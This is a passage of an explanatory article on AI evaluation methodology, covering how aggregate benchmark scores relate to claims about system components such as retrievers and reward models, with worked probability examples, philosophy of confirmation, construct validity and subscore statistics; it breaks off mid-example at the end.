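# Judging which claims about an AI system's parts its overall evaluation score supports

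## What an overall score combines, and what people claim from it

To evaluate an artificial intelligence (AI) system, someone gives it a set of tasks, grades the results and reports how well it did. Evaluators of language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, mostly use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. That rule usually reduces performance to a single number (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). Developers cite these numbers when they release a model. The European Union's AI Act also relies on benchmarks for purposes such as deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

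An overall score is an *aggregate score*, meaning one number computed from many results, by averaging or another method. People who cite it often want to draw a conclusion about one part of the system. For example, a company finds that its assistant answers 72% of customers' questions correctly, and its engineers infer that the search step works. The search step is a *component*, meaning a part of a model, method or system that someone could remove, replace or test separately. The engineers' conclusion is a *component claim*, meaning a statement about one such part. A component claim needs its own evidence because a system can score well despite a weak part.

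### What goes into the number

The most familiar overall score is an average over test items. A score of 72% on 500 questions means 360 correct answers, but it doesn't show which 360. *Item-level data*, the result on each question or task, can completely change how a score should be read. *ClosureBench* (2026) tests whether a model adjusts its answer when the rules about missing information change, so that an unstated fact counts as false under one rule and as unknown under another. On some items, the rule makes no difference to the answer. Two fixed baselines reached 70% and 90% overall accuracy on the benchmark, but both scored 0% on the stricter measure, which gives credit only for getting all three variants of a scenario right.

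Other scores average whole subtests. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests whether language models can plan experiments for a paper after reading its method section and, separately, whether they can spot experiments missing from a finished submission. The overall score is the mean of the scores on the two tasks. Models that did better on one task tended to do worse on the other, which the mean alone does not show.

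An overall score may also combine repeated runs. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so researchers run it several times and must choose how to combine the results. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of AI agents that search the web, uses two rules: avg@4 is the average accuracy over four runs, while pass@4 counts a question as solved if any of the four runs solved it. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the agent built on MiniMax M2.5 scored 60.4 by avg@4 and, in the paper's pilot study, about 73 by pass@4.

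Finally, a score can combine the working parts of a system. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), distinguishes the model from the system that developers build around it, which may add a search step, input and output filters, and tools that let the model act. The software around a model in a test is its *harness*, or scaffold: prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that prompt formats, settings and execution conditions are all part of what an evaluation measures. If that is right, a score reported under a model's name is a score for the model and its harness together.

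### Three kinds of component claim

Two components serve as recurring examples. The first is a *reward model*, which scores answers. Developers use these scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. The model being trained is called the *policy*. The second is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a neural network used in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers train an SAE to rewrite a model's internal activations, the numbers passing through it, as a few active features out of a large dictionary. They hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise.

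People make three different kinds of claim about such parts. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of claim | What it amounts to | Reward model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-task claim | The part does its own job well | It gives the better of two answers the higher score in 85% of pairs | Each of its features responds to one recognisable concept |
| Contribution claim | The whole scores higher with the part than without it | The policy solves more problems after training with it than after the same training without it | A lie detector that reads its features catches more lies than one that does not |
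| Explanation claim | The part helps for the reason its authors give | The policy improved because the reward model recognises sound reasoning, not because it favours long answers | The detector improved because the features track deception, not the topic of conversation |

An own-task claim can be true while the matching contribution claim is false. A reward model may rank answers well and still add nothing, for example if the policy already avoids every answer that the reward model would mark down. A part can also contribute much more to one system than to another with nearly the same overall score. The agents built on MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 60.4 and 61.4 on BrowseComp. When *LiveBrowseComp* removed the search tools, MiniMax still solved 44.5% of the questions by pass@4, but DeepSeek solved only 20.4%. Search had added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek. On new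 questions about facts from the previous 90 days, where every model scored below 2% from memory, MiniMax scored 28.0 with search and DeepSeek 38.3.

Even a part's score on its own task is usually an aggregate. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) proves that a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers is a weighted sum of its ability to rank the better answer higher when the two differ in quality and its ability to give equal scores when they do not. Each weight is the share of that kind of pair in the test, so if few pairs are of equal quality, the accuracy depends little on how the reward model handles them.

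### Terms for the evidence

A *baseline* is a result from something simpler, such as random guessing or an older method, used for comparison. Without one, a high score may mean little. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions from a collection of ten passages and retrieves six of them each time. Six passages picked at random would include a relevant one 73.2% of the time.

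*Ablation* means removing or replacing a part and measuring the whole again. It has a precedent in neuroscience. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) recounts how researchers learned what brain regions do by examining patients with damage to them. Interpretability researchers ablate a component of a network by setting its values to zero or to their average, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes. Ablation is the natural evidence for a contribution claim, and scientists expect it. Abramovich and Chechik checked 50 conference submissions whose reviewers had asked for a missing ablation, and in 41 cases the authors accepted the request. When two parts change at once, their joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. This difference is called the *interaction*.

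Ablation alone does not show why a part helps. To test that, an evaluator can use a *placebo control*, a version in which the part is present but lacks the property that supposedly makes it work, such as a reward model that hands out random rewards. *LiveBrowseComp* includes a test that can serve as a placebo control, though the paper doesn't use the term. The researchers left the search tool running but deleted every document that supported the right answer. Six models averaged 26.1 with no search and 6.2 with the altered search, so searching alone brought no benefit. However, the remaining documents included some chosen to look relevant and mislead the agent, which may account for part of the drop.

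The *standard error* of a score indicates how far it would typically move by chance if the evaluator drew a fresh set of similar questions. For a proportion p of correct answers on n independent questions, it is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 2.0 percentage points for a score of 72% on 500 questions. Many reports of benchmark results omit it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

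The same review concerns *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. A precise score on a mathematics benchmark may be a poor guide to mathematical reasoning if models can recall the answers. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

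### One score from three different systems

A small calculation shows how much an aggregate score can leave open. Suppose an assistant answers questions from a company's manuals. A retriever, the search component, looks for the document that contains the answer and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the reply. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation. Let r be the probability that the retriever finds the right document, g the probability of a correct answer when it does, and m the probability of a correct answer when it does not. The model can still be right in that last case, from memory or by a lucky guess. The overall score is then

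score = r·g + (1−r)·m

Three quite different systems all score 72%:

| r | g | m | Correct with the document | Correct without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 72% |

So a score of 72% could come from a system whose retriever succeeds nine times in ten or from one whose retriever fails half the time. A larger test would shrink the standard error around 72%, but we still couldn't tell which, because there would still be one equation with three unknowns.

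If g and m hold steady, raising r by 0.1 adds 0.1 × (g−m) to the score. That is 8 points for the system with r = 0.9, 9 points for the one with r = 0.8, and only 3.6 points for the one with r = 0.5, even though its retriever is the worst. The effects of r and g also interact. When r = 0.8, g = 0.8 and m = 0, the score is 64%. Raising either r or g to 0.9 adds 8 points, while raising both adds 17, one more than the sum of the separate gains.

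Some analyses leave m out. *Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) openly assumes that a model cannot answer correctly from the wrong passages, which makes the score r·g. Measurements do not always support this assumption. In one of the 27 set-ups tested in *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026), the language model Apertus judged factual claims from the dataset FEVER, where only two answers are possible. A retriever that matches passages by meaning found everything needed for 60.3% of the claims, and Apertus was right on 75.3%. A retriever that matches words found everything needed for only 45.6%, but accuracy was slightly higher, at 75.9%.

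The paper's conditional probabilities give values of about 0.85 for g and 0.61 for m with retrieval by meaning, and about 0.87 and 0.66 with word matching. The values changed even though the language model didn't, because each retriever succeeds on different questions and returns different wrong passages when it fails. The formula is therefore exact for a single system but only a rough guide to what happens when the retriever is swapped. With the lower hit rate and the old g and m, it predicts 71.9%, four points below Apertus's actual score.

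Measuring r directly would tell the three 72% systems apart. This means checking, for each question, whether the right document was among those retrieved. *Unjamming Deferrals* did this by having three people mark the passages that contained each answer, without seeing what the retriever had returned. Sorting the assistant's answers by whether the retriever succeeded then gives g and m as well.

Two seemingly easier substitutes are inadequate. One is to give the model the right document every time, which estimates g. The results would be 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, so the systems with r = 0.8 and r = 0.5 would look the same. The other is to turn retrieval off and treat the resulting accuracy as m. On a legal benchmark in *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025), accuracy was 27% with no retrieval but about 9% when the retriever ran and missed, which suggests that wrong passages make a model less accurate than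 it would be from memory alone.

Both runs are still useful for checking whether the overall score responds to retrieval at all. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, Cengiz (2026) gave a language model 300 three-option questions from Polish legal entrance examinations. It answered 92.7% correctly with no documents, 96.3% with the retriever that most often ranked the right article first, and 94.3% when Cengiz supplied the right article directly. Neither of the other two results differed significantly from the 96.3%. That retriever ranked the right article first for 72.3% of the questions whose article was in the collection, against 61.7% for a standard keyword method, a real difference in quality that barely shows in the answers. Cengiz concluded that answer accuracy could not measure retrieval on this examination.

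To judge claims about a system's parts, an evaluator first writes down each claim separately, then breaks down the overall score, and then removes or replaces parts and separates the model from its harness. Reward models and interpretability techniques need further tests suited to what they do. The evaluator can give a verdict on each claim only after these steps.

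## Stating the separate claims and what would support each

Suppose a company announces, "Our new assistant wins 64% of comparisons with the old one, thanks to a reward model that judges substance, not length." Many real announcements also give a number, credit one part of the system for it, and explain why that part deserves the credit. The evaluator's first task is to split the sentence into claims that could be true or false separately. The company measured only the win rate, so graders may have preferred the new answers for reasons unrelated to the reward model, or the reward model may have improved the answers while still favoring long ones.

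Next to each claim, the evaluator writes down a result that would count against it, because if no outcome of a test could count against a claim, no outcome can support it. The probability of a claim before a test equals the average of its probabilities after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely those outcomes are. So if one outcome would raise the probability, another must lower it.

### Why support for a headline may not reach its parts

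It is tempting to skip this step and reason that the win rate supports the headline, the headline includes the claim about length, and so the win rate supports the claim about length. A short calculation shows that this reasoning fails. Take two of the claims:

- A: training with the reward model made the assistant's answers better.
- B: the reward model gives no credit for length in itself.

Suppose that A and B are independent and that each has a probability of 0.5 before the test, so "A and B" has a probability of 0.25. The test is a comparison by graders, who prefer the new answers by a clear margin. This result has a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.3 if A is false, because some other change in the new version might also have pleased the graders. B makes no difference to it. The overall probability of the result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, and Bayes' theorem gives

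P(A and B | result) = 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.375

P(B | result) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 0.5

The probability that A and B are both true rose from 0.25 to 0.375 only because the probability of A rose from 0.5 to 0.75. The probability of B stayed at 0.5 because the comparison does not test B. If the graders had not preferred the new answers, the probability of A would have dropped to 0.125 and that of B would still be 0.5.

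A result can even support the conjunction while counting against one of its parts. Suppose the evaluator also measures length and finds that the graders preferred the new answers, which were much longer. This result is quite likely if the reward model improves answers and also favours long ones (A only). It is somewhat less likely if both claims are true, since better answers sometimes need more words. If B alone is true, nothing makes the answers better or longer, so the example sets the result's probability to zero.

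| Which claims are true | Probability before | Probability of this result | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| A only | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5625 |
| B only | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.0625 |

The probability of "A and B" again rises from 0.25 to 0.375. But B is true only in the "A and B" and "B only" rows, so its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.375. A company could truthfully report that the evidence made its headline more likely, even though the same evidence made the statement about length less likely.

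A result raises the probability of a claim exactly when the result is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The result here has probability 0.3 if B is true and 0.5 if B is false, so it lowers the probability of B. The evaluator has to make this comparison for each claim, because the same comparison for the whole headline can give the opposite answer.

### Hempel's condition and Carnap's objection

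In the 1940s the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed a principle that would permit the faulty inference. His *special consequence condition* was one of several conditions he thought any theory of confirmation, or evidential support, should meet. It says that if evidence confirms a hypothesis, it also confirms whatever follows logically from that hypothesis. Since B follows from "A and B", any evidence that supports the headline claim would also support the claim about length.

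The condition has some appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) explains that philosophers have often used it to justify predictions. If observing white swans confirms that all swans are white, it should also confirm that the next swan will be white, because that follows from the general statement.

Rudolf Carnap answered with a counterexample, which *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* presents as a chess tournament. Ten players have equal chances of winning. The locals are one junior man, two junior women and two senior men. The visitors are two junior men and three senior women. Suppose we then learn that a woman won. The probability that a visitor won rises from 1/2 to 3/5, because three of the five women are visitors. The weaker statement that the winner was a visitor or a senior follows from "a visitor won", yet its probability falls from 7/10 to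 3/5, because it excludes only the three local juniors, two of whom are women.

"Confirm" can mean to raise a hypothesis's probability or to make the hypothesis highly probable. The encyclopedia article *Confirmation Theory* calls the second *absolute confirmation*. Hempel's condition holds for absolute confirmation, because B is true whenever "A and B" is, so if "A and B" has a probability of 0.95, B must have at least that probability. But Hempel can hardly have meant absolute confirmation, since he held that a single black raven confirms that all ravens are black, and one raven cannot make that highly probable. Likewise, a single evaluation result usually changes a hypothesis's probability without settling whether it is true. In both calculations above, the conjunction ended at 0.375, which guarantees only that B is at least that probable.

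A related puzzle is the *problem of irrelevant conjunction*. On the hypothetico-deductive view of science, evidence confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis and background assumptions together entail the evidence, and the assumptions alone do not. Adding an unrelated statement to the hypothesis doesn't stop it from entailing the evidence. So on this view, a test that confirms that an agent's memory module prevents repeated mistakes also confirms that the module prevents repeated mistakes *and* works like human memory.

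The philosopher Theo Kuipers thought this was tolerable because the attached statement gets no confirmation on its own. In the Bayesian analysis in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, support for the conjunction likewise does not pass to the irrelevant part, and the conjunction gains less support than the relevant part alone. In the first calculation above, A gained 0.25 and "A and B" only 0.125. Both replies protect a reader who judges the parts of the headline separately, but not one who accepts it whole. The opposite step, inferring a larger claim from separately supported ones, has its own difficulties and belongs with the final verdict.

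### Glymour on testing one hypothesis within a theory

These arguments show when evidence fails to support a claim. Clark Glymour tried to explain how evidence can support one part of a larger theory, even when that part isn't directly about the data. In his 1980 account, known as *bootstrapping*, evidence confirms a hypothesis relative to a theory. A scientist uses other parts of the theory to calculate an instance of the hypothesis from the data. The calculation counts as support only if different data could have given a result that conflicts with the hypothesis.

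The retrieval equation from the previous section can serve as an example. Solving it for r, the retriever's success rate, with g and m again the accuracy when the retriever succeeds and when it fails, gives

r = (score − m) / (g − m)

Suppose the engineers claim that r is at least 0.75, and an earlier audit of the same system found g = 0.9 and m = 0. An overall score of 72% then gives r = 0.8, which supports the claim, while a score of 54% would have given r = 0.6 and counted against it. This test of the retriever depends on the audit's values for g and m. If m were 0.54, the same 72% would give r = 0.5 and refute the claim.

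Suppose there was no audit. The engineers assumed m = 0 and r = 0.8, calculated g as 0.72/0.8 = 0.9, and then used that g to "confirm" that r is 0.8. They would have got 0.8 from any score. With a score of 54%, for example, g would have been 0.675 and r would again have been 0.8. Glymour's requirement rules out this kind of confirmation.

The main objection to Glymour's definition is that it is too permissive. In 1983 David Christensen constructed cases that satisfied it even though the evidence seemed irrelevant to the hypothesis. Glymour replied the same year by adding a condition that excludes these cases, as Żytkow (1986) recounts in *What Revisions Does Bootstrap Testing Need?* According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several commentators still think his account has much the same difficulties as the hypothetico-deductive view, partly because both depend on auxiliary assumptions.

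That dependence is also a practical problem for evaluators. On the simplest hypothetico-deductive definition, almost any result can confirm almost any compatible hypothesis if we assume "if the hypothesis is true, this result will occur". Many conclusions about AI components rest on an unstated assumption of this kind, such as "if the reward model works, the assistant will win at least 60% of comparisons". With that assumption, a win rate of 64% confirms, on this definition, that the reward model works. The assumption therefore needs its own evidence, and evaluators should list it as a separate claim.

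Some philosophers also apply the *use-novelty* criterion, under which a result cannot confirm a theory if someone used that result to build it, because the theory was then bound to fit. If the company tried twenty versions of its reward model and kept the one that reached 64% on these comparisons, the 64% is poor evidence for that version. Statisticians apply the same idea when they fit a model to one part of their data and test it on the rest.

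### Mayo on tests that could have failed

Deborah Mayo, a critic of use-novelty, instead requires a *severe test*. A claim has passed one only if the test would probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. "Probably" refers to how often this would happen if the test were run many times, not to anyone's degree of belief.

If A is false, the graders still have a 0.3 probability of preferring the new answers in a comparison, so a single comparison has a 70% chance of exposing the error. Three independent repetitions would all favour the new answers with a probability of 0.3³ = 0.027, so together they test A much more severely. To be independent, the repetitions would need new training runs, questions and graders, because reusing any of these could carry the same flaw into every comparison.

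Repeating the comparison does not help test B. If A is true, the probability that all three comparisons favour the new answers is 0.9³ = 0.729, whether or not the reward model rewards length. B needs a different kind of test, such as having the reward model score an answer and a padded copy of it. If the model rewards length, it will probably give the copy a higher score.

Larry Laudan objected that Mayo's approach risks a "balkanization" of science, in which researchers pile up scattered experimental findings and lose sight of the theories these are supposed to support. It is unclear how to calculate the probability of a result "if general relativity is false", since the theory could be false in so many ways. Mayo published a defence in 2010. One possible reply is that knowing which parts of a theory have passed severe tests is useful even when the theory as a whole has no grade. Laudan's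 objection is also weaker for claims about a system's components than for grand theories. Mayo's approach is most credible where experimenters can control what interferes with a result, and an engineer who can remove a reward model and retrain has a good deal of control.

### Matching measurements to claims in AI evaluation

AI researchers have reached a similar position by drawing on psychological testing. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from a 1955 remark by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A benchmark score may be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. For example, a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably also solve textbook linear algebra questions, but its success is much weaker evidence of human-level mathematical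 reasoning.

Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether a claim is about a *criterion*, which an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a given textbook, or a *construct*, an abstract quality such as reasoning ability that an evaluator can measure only indirectly. They then ask whether the evaluator measured what the claim is about and, if not, whether the measurement bears on the claim directly or only through a construct. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the evaluator measured.

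They try this out on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, using only the evidence in the paper that introduced it:

- For the claim that a system answers such multiple-choice questions accurately, the benchmark measures the very thing in question. What remains to check is whether it covers the subjects properly and whether the result holds for other sets of questions. Experts wrote the questions, which helps, but some topics may be missing.
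- The claim that a system answers scientific questions well in general needs evidence that GPQA scores predict success elsewhere, for instance in real graduate examinations. Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence.
- The claim that a system has general reasoning ability needs the most. GPQA scores should agree with other measures of reasoning (*convergent validity*) and should not simply reflect something else, such as memorised facts (*discriminant validity*). Neither had been shown.

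Researchers can check convergence with existing data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that if MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate to some degree. A deeper difficulty for construct claims is that AI researchers have no explicit map of how abilities relate to one another and to test results, according to Salaudeen and colleagues. Psychologists do have such a map, which Cronbach and Meehl called a *nomological network*. Without one, two evaluators may disagree about what "reasoning" includes and have no agreed way to settle it.

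The framework's main examples concern whole models, but the same questions work for parts. An own-task claim, such as "the reward model ranks 85% of these pairs correctly", is about a criterion, and so is a contribution claim, which concerns the difference between two scores. Most explanation claims, such as "the reward model judges substance", are about a construct, so an explanation claim usually needs more evidence than the contribution claim it accompanies. The framework also allows partial success. Evidence that doesn't establish that the reward model judges substance may still establish that it does not favour padded copies.

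### What benchmark papers report

The review by Bean and colleagues mentioned in the previous section is the largest attempt, among the works discussed here, to find out how often benchmark makers supply this sort of evidence. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of them covered from 2018 or 2020 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with a language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those papers and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks and scoring it used, and what its authors claimed.

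Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the quality they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, which is about 37% of all the papers. Another 21.8% gave no definition, so about 59% of the benchmarks lacked a widely accepted definition of what they measured. An evaluator testing a headline claim that a component improves "alignment" or "reasoning" may have to settle on a meaning for the term before any evidence can count.

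Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed treated their target as a composite of several abilities, and they recommend measuring those abilities separately. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its makers attributed its difficulty to reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but solving the problems also takes arithmetic. A model could gain points through any of these abilities, so a higher score alone would not support a claim that a new training method had improved its logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as a generally valid test of school mathematics but are more cautious about its use as a test of logical reasoning.

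Comparisons that might distinguish one explanation from another were uncommon. 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others for similar qualities, 32.4% included a human baseline, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, conclude from the review that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading, which goes further than the data. The reviewers recorded only what the papers reported, and a benchmark may measure its target well even if its makers never demonstrated it. The papers credited with some evidence of validity also include some whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The reviewers' judgements were uncertain too. When a second reviewer repeated the work for 46 papers, agreement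 averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also omits many benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It does establish that an evaluator cannot assume a benchmark's paper contains the evidence for a claim.

### A list of claims for one headline

In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) keep a "claim ledger" that lists, for each claim, the question, the permitted answers and an inference that readers must not draw. They used it to judge a method for detecting faults in the 24 components of a simulated decision-making system. When no component had a fault, the method raised no false detections in the 20 components it could assess. Its true error rate could still be above zero, since even a rate of 13.9% would produce no errors in 20 cases about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.139)²⁰ ≈ 0.05). In the ledger, they therefore record that the rate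 is probably below the 20% limit they had set in advance, and they rule out any stronger conclusion.

They also kept "not evaluated" apart from "evaluated, and nothing found". The system used some components too rarely to provide evidence about them, so 17 of the 72 combinations of component and operating condition initially received no verdict. These results come from a single simulator, and the thresholds would not carry over to other systems. But the distinction matters for any list of component claims, because an untested claim is neither supported nor defeated.

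The table does the same for the company's headline. It includes two unstated claims the headline depends on: that a preferred answer is a better answer, and that the improvement came from the trained model rather than from new software around it.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence needed | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders prefer the new assistant's answers | About the whole | Comparisons on 400 new questions by graders who don't know which assistant wrote which answer | A win rate below 55%, within two standard errors of an even split |
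| A preferred answer is a better answer | About the test | Experts' checks of the same answers for errors and omissions | The preferred answers contain as many errors as the others |
| The reward model ranks the better of two answers higher | Own-task | Its rankings of new pairs that experts have judged | It does no better than a rule that always picks the longer answer |
| The reward model gives no credit for length in itself | Own-task | Its scores for answers and for padded copies of them | It regularly scores the padded copies higher |
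| Training with the reward model made the answers better | Contribution | Repeated training runs with and without it, alike in every other way | The answers improve just as much without it |
| The gain comes from the trained model, not from new software around it | Contribution | The old and new models in the same software | The old model does as well as the new one |
| The reward model helps because it judges substance | Explanation | A placebo control: the same training with a reward that depends only on length | The placebo produces the same improvement |

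## Breaking the score down by item, subject and scoring rule

An evaluator can check some claims about a system's parts from the results behind a published score, without running anything new. They need the result on each item, the weight of each item or subtest, and the rule that combined the results into the score.

HELM, a set of language-model benchmarks from Stanford University, publishes part of this breakdown. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reproduces HELM's record for a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's mean score across five equally weighted benchmarks is 0.634, and its score on one of them, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions called MMLU-Pro, is 0.713. The other four therefore average (5 × 0.634 − 0.713)/4 = 0.614. They cover graduate-level science, following instructions, requests from real users and competition mathematics. Many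 sets of four scores have that average, so a claim about GPT-4o's mathematics needs the mathematics score.

Reuel and colleagues built a public database that files each score under a benchmark, a subset of that benchmark and a scoring rule. They label HELM's mean as a summary so that nobody counts it as a sixth benchmark. The database holds 101,955 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the public record omits at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the database's 5% threshold. Reported scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some of these disagreements may be errors in the database, because its software correctly identified only 77.4% of a sample of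 benchmark names and so may have compared different tests.

Subtest scores still don't show which questions a model got right. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) asks evaluators to publish each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. The paper comes with a repository of more than 10.7 million such responses from 444 models. The usual objection to publishing questions is that they end up in training data. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, suggests using secure access or independent auditors when developers cannot release the raw data.

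### Mean, minimum and maximum

*Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores 0.92 on reasoning, 0.41 on factuality, 0.95 on fluency and 0.88 on coherence. The mean of 0.79 suggests a competent model, but the minimum is 0.41 and the maximum is 0.95.

All three rules sort the scores from highest to lowest, multiply each by a weight, and add the results, with weights that sum to 1. Putting all the weight on the first score gives the maximum, putting it all on the last gives the minimum, and equal weights give the mean. Other weights are possible, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which count the weaker scores more and give 0.71. Gilda and Gilda don't require a particular rule, but they want evaluators to state which one they used and why.

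The right rule depends on the claim. The minimum suits a claim that a system is good enough in every respect, especially when failing in one respect makes success in the others less useful. For example, a coherent answer is of little use if it is false. The maximum suits a claim that a system *can* do something. The pass@4 rule from the first section is a maximum over four runs. The mean suits a claim about typical performance, provided the weights match how often each kind of task comes up in use.

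Gilda and Gilda ranked 54 models on the ten tests in HELM Lite, a version of HELM, once by mean score and once by lowest score. The two rankings were broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.89, but no model was in the top five of both, and one model moved 21 places.

This does not show that the minimum gives the better ranking. A minimum is only meaningful if the scores are on comparable scales, and HELM Lite mixes accuracy with BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference translation. Good translations often get a low BLEU score because there are many ways to translate a sentence. Gilda and Gilda list translation, at 0.26, as a weakest subtask in HELM Lite, so their second ranking may largely rank the models on translation.

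### How large a difference in a subscore must be

A subject score is based on fewer questions than the total, so chance affects it more. For example, a benchmark might have 1,000 questions, 100 in each of ten subjects. If a system answers 80% correctly, the formula in the first section gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points for the total and 4 points for one subject.

When two such systems answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times that of each score. For one subject, the difference has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the scores must differ by about 11 points (1.96 × 5.7) to be significantly different at the usual 95% level. If the systems' true accuracies differ by 11 points, the measured difference will be significant only about half the time. A non-significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the systems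 are equally accurate.

Testing all ten subjects also raises the chance of a false positive. If the systems are equally good at everything, the chance that at least one subject shows a "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate among the ten tests, so each test must meet a 0.5% standard. This raises the required difference to about 16 points.

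Chance also affects claims about a system's strongest and weakest subjects. If its true accuracy is 80% in all ten subjects, its lowest subject score will average about 74% and its highest about 86%. A developer who finds the lowest score, adds a component to raise it and tests again will probably see an improvement even if the component does nothing.

Both systems usually answer the same questions, which allows a more sensitive comparison. The evaluator counts only the questions where they disagree, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't show which system is better. If the systems are equally good and disagree on k of n questions, the standard error of the difference is √k/n. Two unrelated systems with 80% accuracy would disagree on about 32 questions in 100, which gives the same 5.7 points as before. Two versions of one system, with and without a component, might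 disagree on only 12, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points.

| Comparison at about 80% accuracy | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 questions, unpaired | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| One subject of 100 questions, unpaired | 5.7 points | 11 points |
| The same, with a Bonferroni correction for ten subjects | 5.7 points | 16 points |
| One subject, paired, with 12 disagreements | 3.5 points | 7 points |

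Pairing requires item-level data. These formulas also assume that questions are independent. If ten questions concern the same passage, one misreading can make all ten answers wrong, so the true standard error is larger than the formulas give.

For very small groups of questions, an evaluator can move each group's score towards a prediction based on other data, moving it further when the group has fewer questions. Statisticians call this *empirical Bayes* estimation. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) found that, on multiple-choice benchmarks, this typically reduced the mean squared error by 19% for groups of 10 questions and by 14% for groups of 50. Using the prediction alone, without the group's own results, increased the error by 52% for groups of 50.

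### When a subscore tells more than the total

Sometimes the total score predicts a system's ability in a subject better than the subject score does, because the total has much less random error. Under a criterion the statistician Shelby Haberman gave in 2008, a subject score adds value if it predicts the system's true accuracy in that subject better than the total does. True accuracy is the accuracy the system would have on an endless supply of similar questions.

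Haberman's comparison uses *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between systems and not chance. A subscore adds value when

reliability of the subscore > r² × reliability of the total

where r is the correlation, across systems, between true accuracy in the subject and true accuracy overall.

Suppose the systems' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, both in the subject and overall. The subscore's standard error is 4 points, so its reliability is 25/(25 + 16) = 0.61. The total's reliability is 25/(25 + 1.6) = 0.94. If r is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.76, which is above 0.61, so the total predicts true accuracy in the subject better than the subscore does. The subscore is the better predictor if r is 0.7, because the right-hand side is then only 0.46.

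Whether the subscore adds value also depends on which systems the evaluator compares. With a standard deviation of 15 points, as in a mix of weak and strong models, the subscore adds value whenever r is below about 0.97. Among a few leading models with similar scores, it often adds nothing.

Real benchmarks can be very highly correlated. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) analysed the six benchmarks on the first version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. All six were strongly related to a single underlying factor, although TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, measured something rather different from the others. But the single-factor model fitted the data poorly, with an error index of 0.304. Statisticians commonly look for a value below about 0.08, so one number did not fully describe the AI models.

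### Better on every kind of task, worse overall

A comparison of totals can point the wrong way if the systems faced different mixes of tasks. In this example, each system attempted 1,000 tasks:

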